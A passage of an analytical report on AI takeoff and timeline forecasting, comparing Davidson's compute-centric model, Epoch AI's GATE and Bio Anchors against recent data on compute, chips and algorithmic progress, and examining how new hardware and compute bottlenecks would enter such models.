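X is compute for experiments, L is human and AI research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is again 1/(1 − ρ), but it now measures how well labour can replace experiments. With compute fixed, the condition for the algorithm loop to accelerate without limit depends on σ.

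| Elasticity, σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > φ |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > φ |
| Below 1 | φ < 0 |

If σ is above 1, a large enough AI workforce can make up for the lack of experiments, so the condition is the same as before. If σ is 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With equal weights on labour and compute, the returns to research would have to exceed 2, so Davidson's 1.25 would no longer be enough. If σ is below 1, more labour can raise research effort only up to a ceiling, so progress accelerates without limit only if each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers alone could then have caused an explosion.

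A ceiling on research effort can still allow a large temporary jump. Suppose labour and experimental compute start out equal and have equal weights, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between them. Unlimited AI labour would then double research effort if σ is 0.5, raise it 4-fold if σ is 0.67, and raise it 32-fold if σ is 0.83. The case for a compute bottleneck therefore depends on how far σ is below 1.

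Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should use more compute per researcher, and a bigger shift implies a higher σ. Over the period, compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose sharply. They estimated σ at 2.58, well into the range where labour can replace compute.

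But researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models, which kept growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the function, replacing X with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. They estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

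The data aren't good enough to show which of these answers is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training each year, as OpenAI reportedly did in 2024. Another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that experiments used about nine times as much compute as final training runs.

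The constant ratio particularly weakens the estimate near zero, because it puts training compute on both sides of the regression. The estimate of σ then depends entirely on how headcount changed with relative wages. If companies hired according to how fast they wanted to grow, whatever the wage, the estimate would be close to zero even if labour could easily replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive and suggest that AI companies could settle the question by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute.

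There are several arguments that compute would be less of a bottleneck than the low estimate implies:

- **Better choice of experiments.** AI researchers could think longer about which ideas to test and try them on small models first. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of useful experiments depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests to large models. They hold this ability fixed, but if AI improved it, the same chips would yield more information.
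- **Fewer frontier experiments so far.** Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and the compute for training runs 4- to 5-fold. If research gets a steady share of capacity, companies can run fewer near-frontier experiments each year. Algorithms have continued to improve anyway, which is hard to explain if σ is close to zero.
- **Research that adapts to the shortage.** Many past algorithmic gains work best at large scale, so they might do little if training runs stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected more compute. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as academic labs already do.
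- **The amount of AI labour.** *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour. It also expects less acceleration in fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics, than in computer science.

The growth of AI labour is the weakest of these replies, because more labour cannot raise a ceiling on research effort. The record of frontier experiments is better evidence, although it depends on how much capacity companies give to research. Davidson acknowledges that experiments and long training runs could slow progress after AGI, but he still expects developers to reach superintelligence within a year of AGI. That seems overconfident if the ceiling could be as low as a doubling of research effort.

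### Testing whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%, so that they don't have to specify exactly how people, AI and compute combine. In their baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. Past progress also affects research directly, usually by making new ideas harder to find.

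They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. It occurs if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the amount of efficiency researchers add in each period by more than 1%, counting both effects. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and below that it gradually slows. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time.

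The condition can be rearranged as

r × e × k > 1

- r is the returns to research, or λ/φ in the earlier notation.
- e is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable.
- k is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have AI companies' staff and compute for experiments, so they set r at 1. Models trained with about 2.7 times as much compute tend to score 6.5 points higher on the ECI. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so k is 6.5.

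The condition therefore requires e to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

There is almost no direct evidence on e, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a 4-fold gain is about 9% per point, since ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough to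 generate a self-sustaining acceleration".

The 9% is probably too high, because engineers may overestimate how much AI helps them and because research needs more than their labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research is also a third, a 4-fold gain in labour productivity raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% per point.

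The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. A more recent estimate, also in their data, puts algorithmic progress at 10-fold a year when every stage of development is included. If research inputs still tripled each year, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%. The engineers' 4-fold gain would then be enough to reach it, if taken at face value. The conclusion therefore depends on discounting the engineers' report, which seems reasonable but is hard to do precisely.

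An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If AI had made researchers 1.4 times as productive after the first 10 points and 4 times after all 16, the return on the last 6 would be about 17% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The main calculation leaves out the investment loop because it is slower, but including it makes the condition easier to meet. At 9% per point, the algorithm loop provides a little under 0.6 of the 1 required. If each ECI point also raised a developer's compute budget by about 7%, and suppliers could keep up, larger training runs would provide the rest. Whether investment could contribute this much depends largely on the lead times for chips, power and data centres.

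An acceleration might also be brief or narrow. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Some components have little room to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. AI could become much better at optimising algorithms, where it is easy to check whether a change worked, without improving as fast at the wider range of work whose automation GATE and Davidson's model simulate.

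### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies have published several measures of how much AI contributes to their research, which Cunningham and colleagues collect.

| Reported by | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Share of research compute used for internal coding inference | Grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Rose about 8-fold from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026 |
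| Anthropic | Productivity gain that staff attribute to Claude | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | How often Claude made better research decisions than people | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025 |

Companies that benefit when their models look useful reported all of these figures themselves, and most of the figures measure something other than research progress. OpenAI's share grew 100-fold, so it must have started below 1%, and it measures how much compute the coding systems used, not what they achieved. An engineer who merges eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as many discoveries. In a broader METR survey, technical workers reported smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

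Tests of what AI can do without people give mixed results. According to the companies' own reports, recent models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

METR also tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% gain in speed takes about $2,500 of human contributors' labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This is only one task, and the agents' results come from a single run. Still, if agents generally exhaust the easy improvements this quickly, spending more on agents would add much less to research than OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests.

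A modeller could use this evidence to set AI's current contribution to research above zero, but shouldn't enter a 4-fold or 8-fold gain as a multiplier on research effort. More useful data would include what companies spend on staff, experiments and AI labour, and how much faster they complete whole research projects with a better AI model.

### What trend extrapolation misses

In Davidson's simulations with his best-guess inputs, going from 20% to full automation takes about 12 years if AI doesn't contribute to research or economic growth, and about 5 years if it does. Automation also brings the date of full automation forward by about six years compared with Bio Anchors, and faster growth in spending brings it forward by about two more.

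Most of the acceleration comes late. The table gives the median doubling times in his simulations.

| Years before full automation | Hardware price-performance | Algorithmic efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

In Davidson's model, progress in chips and algorithms speeds up so little between ten and five years before full automation that a forecaster could mistake it for a steady trend. A steady trend's good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence that the feedback loops won't matter later. The model's figures for world output are probably too optimistic, as Davidson acknowledges, because he leaves out the time firms need to adopt AI.

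Extrapolation can also include some of the feedback loops by accident. If algorithms now triple in efficiency each year, they double about every 0.6 years, which is faster than Davidson's simulations show two years before full automation. Some of that speed may already come from AI's help with research. A modeller who starts from the recent trend and then adds the full effect of automation would count that help twice. To avoid this, the modeller has to estimate how much AI already contributes and add only the further increase.

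## Running the model and testing its results

### A model worked by hand

Suppose that the largest training run in late 2026 uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and that full automation requires 10^33 effective FLOP, measured with late-2026 algorithms. The requirement is an illustration, not an estimate. The distance between the two is

log(10^33) − log(5 × 10^26) = 33 − 26.7 = 6.3 OOMs

If higher spending adds 0.53 OOMs a year, cheaper chips add 0.17 and better algorithms add 0.5, all close to recent rates, the total is 1.2 OOMs a year. Developers then cover the 6.3 OOMs in 6.3/1.2 = 5.3 years, or by early 2032.

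Spending might not keep growing for that long. If it stops growing after year 3, developers will have covered 3.6 OOMs by then. Better chips and algorithms would have to cover the other 2.7 OOMs at 0.67 a year, which takes another 4.0 years, for a total of 7.0 years. Both dates leave out feedback, since AI doesn't speed up research or attract more investment in this model.

The same slowdown in spending matters much more if the requirement is high:

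| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Years if all three continue | Years if spending stops growing after year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10^33 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| 10^36 | 7.8 | 11.5 |

Developers reach 10^30 before the slowdown starts, so the slowdown doesn't change that date, but it delays 10^36 by almost four years. A forecaster who is unsure about the compute requirement should therefore expect a distribution of dates with a long tail on the late side.

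The compute requirement also needs adjusting for algorithmic progress since its base year. Davidson's median requirement is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved by 0.5 OOMs a year since then, they have gained 3 OOMs, and the requirement is 10^33 FLOP with late-2026 algorithms. If their efficiency has only doubled every 2.5 years, as he assumed, it is about 10^35.3. Starting from 10^35.3, developers would need 7.2 years if algorithms improve by 0.5 OOMs a year from now on, or 10.5 years if they stay at the slower rate. Changing the assumed pace of algorithmic progress can therefore double the wait, because it affects both how much progress is still needed and how fast developers make it.

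### Davidson's 10,000 simulations

In a Monte Carlo analysis, a modeller draws a random value for every input, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertainty in the inputs affects the predicted date. Davidson's analysis has 10,000 runs.

For most inputs he chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, meaning one that makes takeoff faster. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value, with each half spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. With values of 1, 10 and 1,000, for example, half of the draws would be between 1 and 10 and the other half between 10 and 1,000. He drew the compute requirement from his adjusted version of Cotra's distribution instead.

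Some inputs are likely to be high or low together, so he also built in correlations:

- If spending grows quickly in one area of AI, such as software research, it probably grows quickly in the others. He made this correlation strong.
- If AGI needs a lot of compute, the effective FLOP gap is probably wide, for instance because only the later tasks need long-horizon training.
- If AGI needs little compute, investment can probably grow faster, since it starts from a lower base.

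Some combinations of inputs imply that AI in 2023 could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research and development. Davidson discarded these combinations and redrew every input except the compute requirement, which he kept because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the lack of transformative AI so far. This removed many wide gaps and lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3.

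| Percentile | Year AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks | Years from 20% to 100% | Years from 20% to 100%, lower requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The last column uses a distribution of requirements centred near 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, and both takeoff columns include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Each column is ranked separately, so a row doesn't describe a single run.

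The dates are skewed toward later years, as expected from the hand-worked model. The 20th percentile is 11 years before the median, and the 80th is 27 years after it.

Takeoff is faster here than in Davidson's single best-guess run, where it lasts about five years. The smaller gap lowers the median to about four years, and the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work lowers it further, to about three. For research tasks alone, AI takes longer to go from 20% to 100%, with a median of 4.3 years, because it reaches the first 20% earlier.

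Davidson has doubts about the spread of the results. He thinks he made the correlations too strong, which produces too many extreme outcomes. But no input can fall outside the range he chose for it, which produces too few.

Davidson's own forecast is also wider than the simulation's, so quoting the simulation's results as his view overstates his certainty. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff lasting less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also expects takeoff to be about 30% longer in general, because the model leaves out delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving people to new work. His median stays at 3 years, but his 10th to 90th percentile range is 0.3 to 20 years, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 in the simulation.

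### Which inputs matter most

Davidson also moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. He concluded that these matter most for takeoff speed, in order:

1. The compute requirement for AGI.
2. The effective FLOP gap.
3. How much faster research goes when the research effort doubles.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than other work.
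6. How much the remaining human tasks hold research back.
7. How far extra thinking time can replace training compute.

The returns to hardware research are not among the seven, probably in part because Davidson's estimates of them differ by less than a factor of two, while the plausible compute requirements differ by more than 10 OOMs. Hardware also responds slowly to a research boom, so most of the effect of a change in returns would appear after a short takeoff had ended.

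The ranking is about takeoff speed, so hardware could still be important for timelines. An input can affect the date quite differently from how it affects takeoff speed. A wider FLOP gap, for instance, slows takeoff but brings AGI forward. In the hand-worked model, doubling the contribution of chips from 0.17 to 0.34 OOMs a year brings the date forward by about eight months. Davidson based his range on past GPUs, so the test provides little evidence about a machine that improves in some other way.

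Changing one input at a time also misses how inputs interact. For example, faster software returns might matter a great deal, but only if human tasks don't hold research back. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which accompanied the code Epoch wrote for Davidson, describes the sensitivity analysis as "superficial". The top two inputs seem likely to keep their places because they are so uncertain, but the order below them could easily change.

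### How GATE finds its investment path

Davidson's model can step forward one period at a time because he specifies how spending grows. GATE's planner has to choose spending for every period at once, since the value of a chip bought this year depends on what AI can do in later years. There is no formula for the best spending plan, so Epoch AI searches for it numerically.

Each year, the planner divides output among consumption and four kinds of investment, and divides compute between training and running AI. These seven shares leave five free choices a year, because the output shares must add up to 1 and so must the compute shares. Epoch AI optimises over 160 years, so a plan is a list of 800 numbers. It reports results for only the first 80 years and includes the rest because a planner who expected the world to end in year 80 would stop investing shortly before then.

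The program starts with a guess for all 800 numbers and calculates the total value of the resulting consumption. It then changes each number slightly in whichever direction raises that value, and repeats until further changes hardly help or it reaches a step limit. Developers use the same basic method, gradient descent, to train neural networks.

Gradient descent can get stuck on a plan that no small change would improve, even if a very different plan would be better. The GATE paper still contains an editorial note suggesting an explanation of how the program avoids this. Epoch AI does check that the result isn't worse than a simpler, more restricted policy, which would catch a very poor plan but not a slightly inferior one. The search can also fail to converge when users choose extreme inputs. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, reported that one of his simulations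 never finished. He also found the default inputs very different from what he considers likely.

### The default run and its critics

In GATE's default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only about 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho were surprised that such large effects came so long before full automation.

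A rough calculation shows why they do. GATE's default for ρ, which sets how easily tasks substitute for one another, is −0.65. At that value, if AI labour is plentiful, raising the share of tasks automated from 10% to 30% multiplies total labour input by up to (0.9/0.7)^2.54, or about 1.9. Labour has an exponent of 0.65 in GATE's production function, so output rises by about 50%, even without new ordinary capital. If that happened over two years, the economy would grow by about 23% a year.

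The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025). They put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper barely changed their estimate. Benzell imagined AGI arriving the next day. He guessed that people could do perhaps a quarter of all work remotely, and that AI could take over that work without new machines. Even if AI took over all of that work, he couldn't see how growth would reach 20%, because there wouldn't be time to reinvest the gains or automate physical work.

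They also objected to several parts of the model's structure:

- **One elasticity for everything.** GATE uses a single number for how well any task can substitute for any other, so trimming a hedge and driving a bus are related in the same way as any other pair. Benzell thinks most pairs may be easy to substitute, but that the few pairs that aren't will hold the economy back. He recommends that users choose a more pessimistic value.
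- **An unsupported automation curve.** The link between compute and automated tasks drives the results, yet they saw little justification for its shape. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens, from 55% of the total distance to 40%, the surge in growth came a year later.
- **Saving.** Automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save a different share of it. Benzell had asked for a saving rate that users could set themselves, in place of a planner who chooses it.
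- **Duplicated training.** Competing companies train similar models, while the planner never wastes compute that way. Benzell suggested dividing training compute by five, for five leading labs. That costs 0.7 OOMs, or about seven months at 1.2 OOMs a year.

Their most troubling finding was that they couldn't make GATE produce an ordinary future. Even with the most pessimistic compute requirement it allows, Benzell got 10% growth by 2030. A tool for exploring scenarios should be able to produce one in which little changes.

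Ben Golub, another economist, was more positive in a review that Epoch AI published. He praised GATE for separating the effects of better chips and better software, and he recommended publication in an economics journal. But he warned that the predictions might be fragile because ρ never changes. AI systems that now do routine work for experienced professionals could later supervise or replace them, and human and AI labour would no longer complement each other in the same way. He also questioned Epoch AI's claim that larger models need proportionally less compute to run complex tasks, since the largest models usually cost the most per token. He doubted that the world clearly underinvests in AI research, because companies also ignore the risks they impose on others.

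*On Not Feeling the AGI* criticises GATE for leaving out regulatory, legal and social frictions, which may matter most if there isn't a rapid takeoff.

Epoch AI accepts much of this. Potlogea and Ho call the 23% figure "far too aggressive to be plausible". Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* also acknowledges that AI would often need robots or other equipment to replace people. Potlogea and Ho switched on three add-ons together: the underestimate of research benefits, uncertainty about how far automation will go, and a rule that displaced workers never find other tasks. Growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation and became explosive near full automation.

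That is a good reply to the claim that a few bottlenecks would remove the effect, but it doesn't answer the objection to 2027. The result is about how fast the economy might grow once AI has automated 40% of tasks, not when AI will do so, and a reader can find it plausible and still reject the default dates.

Potlogea and Ho also point out that critics fault GATE both for being too fast and for being too slow. It leaves out the slow spread of new technology, but also AI's contribution to inventions outside computing and the possibility of a software explosion. These omissions don't necessarily cancel out, because slow adoption mostly affects the early years, while new inventions would matter more later. GATE could therefore be much too fast in 2027 and too slow in 2045.

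### Forecasts against the record

By late 2026, there are several years of data to compare with the models' assumptions. The table gives growth in OOMs a year. Davidson's figures are for the period just after investors recognize AI's potential, when spending grows fastest.

| Factor | Bio Anchors | Davidson | GATE at the start | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | Extrapolated to $200 billion, then 0.01 | 0.41 | Chosen by the planner | 0.54 since 2020 |
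| Chip performance per dollar | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.17 since 2023 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 | About 0.48 |

The record for spending and chips comes from Epoch AI's dashboard. The record for algorithms is Crox's estimate of a threefold gain each year, though other estimates range from about 0.2 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year.

Davidson's three figures add up to 0.65 OOMs a year, compared with 1.19 in the record. Even if investors had woken up on the day he published in June 2023, his model would have given about 2.2 OOMs of growth by late 2026, while the record implies about 4.0. Developers have roughly 60 times as much effective compute as he would have expected. Nearly two thirds of the error (in OOMs) comes from algorithms, which is also the least certain part, but physical compute alone grew faster than he assumed.

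Bio Anchors made the same kind of error with chips and algorithms. Its $200 billion limit on spending is harder to judge, since no known training run has cost close to that much. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year from $1 billion, they would reach the limit in a little over four years, so it may be tested around 2030.

Most of the forecast dates are still in the future. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives the median for Bio Anchors as 2050. Davidson's 2053 is probably later because he used his own, higher requirement. Fewer than one in ten of his simulations reached full automation by late 2026, so its absence so far is very weak evidence against his forecast. With the lower requirement, the 10th percentile is 2027, and a few more years without AGI would start to count against that version of the forecast.

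GATE's forecast of 23% world growth in 2027 cannot be tested yet, but the path it predicts to that point has already proved wrong. Its planner's AI investment for 2025 was about sixty times what the big technology companies spent. Epoch AI assumed world growth of about 3% for the year before the simulation starts, and a jump from there to 23% would require far more automation than firms report.

Some of these errors offset each other:

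- **Davidson's spending.** World spending on AI compute has grown about twice as fast in OOMs as he assumed, but the largest run's share has roughly doubled each year, not tripled as he wrote. With a true tripling, his total would be 0.58 OOMs a year, almost exactly right for the wrong reasons.
- **GATE's inputs.** Investment is far too high at the start, while chips and algorithms improve too slowly. For some years, effective compute could look about right even though all three inputs were wrong.
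- **Capability and adoption.** Davidson's slow algorithms make AI arrive too late, but he also leaves out most of the time that firms need to adopt it. A forecast of AI's effect on GDP could be more accurate than either assumption.

In all three models, the errors on chips and algorithms both delay the forecast arrival of AI. Correcting them therefore brings the dates forward, unless the compute requirement is also too low.

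A better test of the requirement may come soon. Davidson's best guess is that automating 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10^32 effective FLOP, measured with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms have improved by 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) since then, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would equal about 5 × 10^29 effective FLOP. The remaining 2.3 OOMs would take about two years at recent rates. If developers train such a model around the end of 2028 and it can readily automate only a few percent of cognitive tasks, either 10^32 is too low or an OOM of algorithmic progress is worth less than an OOM of compute.

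### Tests to apply to any such model

1. Divide the distance by the speed by hand. If the full model gives a very different date, find out which mechanism is responsible and whether there is evidence for it.
2. Check that the requirement and the algorithmic efficiency use the same base year.
3. Look for gains that the modeller has counted twice, such as AI's help with research.
4. Try to make nothing happen. If even the most pessimistic settings produce a boom, the structure of the model has settled the answer before anyone enters the data.
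5. Change two or three uncertain inputs together, including at least one that the modeller ranked as unimportant.
6. Compare each factor with the record separately, since a total can be right by accident.
7. Ask what the model predicts for the next two years, and which result would make its author change the requirement.

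## Finding where new hardware would enter the model

None of the three models has a variable for the type of computing hardware. To represent a replacement for GPUs, a modeller would have to change existing variables, and the result depends heavily on which ones.

### The entry points

- **The level of H.** The new machine does more computation per dollar from the day it goes on sale. As with any gain in H, only new purchases benefit.
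- **The growth rate of H.** A new machine may start out worse and improve faster. In Davidson's fit, a technology with little past research spending improves quickly at first. Catching up can still take a long time. A machine that starts out 1,000 times less cost-effective than a GPU and doubles every year would need 23 years to overtake GPUs that improve by 49% a year.
- **The ceiling on H.** A machine that works on a different physical principle may have a different limit.
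- **The cost of expanding capacity.** GATE's penalty for rapid expansion would be enormous for a machine that hardly anyone owns yet. Suppose the stock of new machines is worth $1 billion and buyers want another $10 billion worth within a year. If the modeller treats the new machines as a separate stock, GATE's default formula puts the bill at $24 trillion. That is absurd, so the modeller would need new settings, which would depend mostly on whether existing fabs can make the machine.
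- **Algorithmic efficiency.** Developers have tuned today's algorithms for GPUs, and the same algorithms may run badly on something else. If H rises 100-fold and S falls tenfold, the net gain is tenfold.
- **The unit.** An analog chip can multiply a whole matrix in one physical process, with no separate operations to count, and a quantum computer's advantage depends on the problem. The modeller would have to ask how many FLOP a GPU needs to get the same result. The answer could differ for every task, in which case no single value of H would be right.

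Some improvements would not change any of these variables. Epoch AI cites an estimate that delays in moving data could severely limit training runs larger than about 10^28 to 10^31 FLOP. A machine with faster connections could make larger runs possible even if each FLOP cost the same.

Energy efficiency, which developers of new hardware often advertise, has little effect on H today. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that running an H100 for five years costs about $3,000, a tenth of its price. A chip with the same price and speed that used no electricity would cut the total cost by only 9%. Efficiency could matter more where AI developers have money for chips but can't get enough power.

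### How GATE's ceiling depends on current chips

By default, GATE's ceiling on H is 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar. Epoch AI describes it as the maximum for "the current paradigm of CMOS microprocessors". CMOS (complementary metal-oxide semiconductor) is the transistor technology in nearly all digital chips today, including GPUs.

The physics comes from Ho and colleagues, who estimate the least energy a CMOS chip could use per operation. Their definition of CMOS covers digital chips that represent information as electric charge, lose energy as heat whenever a transistor switches, and keep memory separate from logic. It excludes analog chips, optical connections, devices based on electron spin, reversible computing, computing inside memory, and carbon nanotube wiring, any of which could have a different limit.

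They add up the energy used by transistors and wires:

energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

- Q_S is the heat from one transistor switch, between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules. The low end is around ten times the theoretical minimum for erasing one bit, because a transistor also has to be reliable.
- N_T is the number of switches per operation, between 30 and 3,000.
- C_L is the capacitance of a metre of wire, or how much charge it takes to raise its voltage.
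- L is the average length of each wire, between 12.5 and 190 nanometres.
- N is the number of wires charged per operation, also between 30 and 3,000.
- V is the supply voltage, between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

Ho and colleagues draw random values from these ranges and invert the result to get operations per joule. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true limit could easily be five times higher or lower.

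Epoch AI gets from there to the ceiling in four steps:

1. It rounds the energy limit to 5 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.
2. It assumes that electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 × 10^6 joules, so one dollar then buys 3.6 × 10^8 joules.
3. It multiplies the two. The product is 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP per dollar, which it rounds to 10^24.
4. It spreads the cost over ten years of use, which gives 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar.

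The calculation includes only the cost of electricity, so it implicitly assumes that the chip itself costs almost nothing. GATE starts with H at 10^18, which leaves room for five orders of magnitude of improvement. Improvements in chip energy efficiency account for less than half of those orders of magnitude.

| Change from an H100 to the ceiling | Approximate gain in H |
|---|---|
| Chips become nearly free, so that electricity is the only cost | 5-fold |
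| Electricity becomes cheaper | 10-fold |
| Chips reach the energy limit for 16-bit arithmetic | 207-fold |
| Chips switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic | 16-fold |

The gains multiply to about 170,000-fold, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000-fold. Electricity prices don't depend on chip design, so a modeller who expects power to stay at 10 cents should lower the ceiling tenfold whatever the hardware.

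### A 4-bit ceiling for a 16-bit starting point

The last row of the table seems to mix two levels of arithmetic precision. GATE's starting value comes from the H100's 16-bit speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, while the ceiling uses the energy limit for 4-bit arithmetic.

The simplest way to multiply two numbers takes a number of steps proportional to the square of their length. Numbers with four times as many bits therefore take about 16 times the energy, and the limit at 16 bits is 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. Epoch AI mentions this figure, rounded to 3 × 10^14, but doesn't use it in the calculation. With the 16-bit figure, the same steps give

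3 × 10^14 × 3.6 × 10^8 / 10 ≈ 10^22 FLOP per year per dollar

That leaves 4 OOMs of room instead of 5. If the higher ceiling is defended on the grounds that developers may eventually train with 4-bit numbers, the starting value should also be for 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's recent chips roughly double in speed when the number of bits halves, so the starting value would be about four times higher and the room about 4.4 OOMs. A 4-bit operation may also contribute less to training than a 16-bit one, in which case the model would have to subtract the difference.

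Another inconsistency, in the opposite direction, is that Epoch AI spreads the cost over ten years here, while GATE's depreciation rate of 30% a year implies an average life of about 3.3 years. Using the shorter life would triple the ceiling, to about 3 × 10^22 at 16 bits. All of these values are within the range GATE lets users choose from, which is 10^21 to 10^25.

### How the ceiling slows progress

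Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate of H by a factor that falls as H approaches the ceiling:

(dH/dt)/H = g × (log H max − log H)/(log H max − log H₀)

Here g is the growth rate H would have without a ceiling, and H₀ is the starting value of H. The factor falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the ceiling. When H is halfway to the ceiling, measured in OOMs, its growth rate is half of g.

The table shows what happens to H over ten years if g stays at the recent rate of 49% a year. Each case changes only one thing, and none accounts for research getting harder.

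| Change to the model | Growth in H over ten years |
|---|---|
| None (ceiling of 10^23) | 29-fold |
| Ceiling corrected to 10^22 | 25-fold |
| Ceiling raised tenfold, to 10^24 | 32-fold |
| Ceiling raised 100,000-fold, to 10^28 | 39-fold |
| No ceiling | 54-fold |
| H jumps tenfold at the start | 148-fold |
| g doubles (in OOMs a year) | 315-fold |

Correcting the mismatch or adding a machine whose only advantage is a higher limit makes little difference within a decade. Even removing the limit doesn't quite double the final value of H. A machine that starts out better or improves faster has a much larger effect.

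The ceiling also slows growth from the first year, which is hard to justify physically. A limit that is several OOMs away needn't make this year's chip harder to design. If progress continued at full speed until it neared the limit, the ceiling would have almost no effect for years and then a very large one. Ho and colleagues report that GPUs have doubled in energy efficiency every 2.7 years. At that rate, the 207-fold improvement still available after the H100, a 2022 chip, would take about 21 years. In that case, a higher ceiling would matter mainly for forecasts that extend into the 2040s.

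### Do past trends already include new machines?

A modeller who extrapolates H and then adds a new kind of machine may be counting its effect twice, because the past trend in H may already reflect earlier switches to new kinds of machine.

Ray Kurzweil argued for this reading of history in his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He plotted calculations per second per $1,000 across the twentieth century and found that growth continued through five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology eventually reached its limits, and another replaced it. He estimated that performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000.

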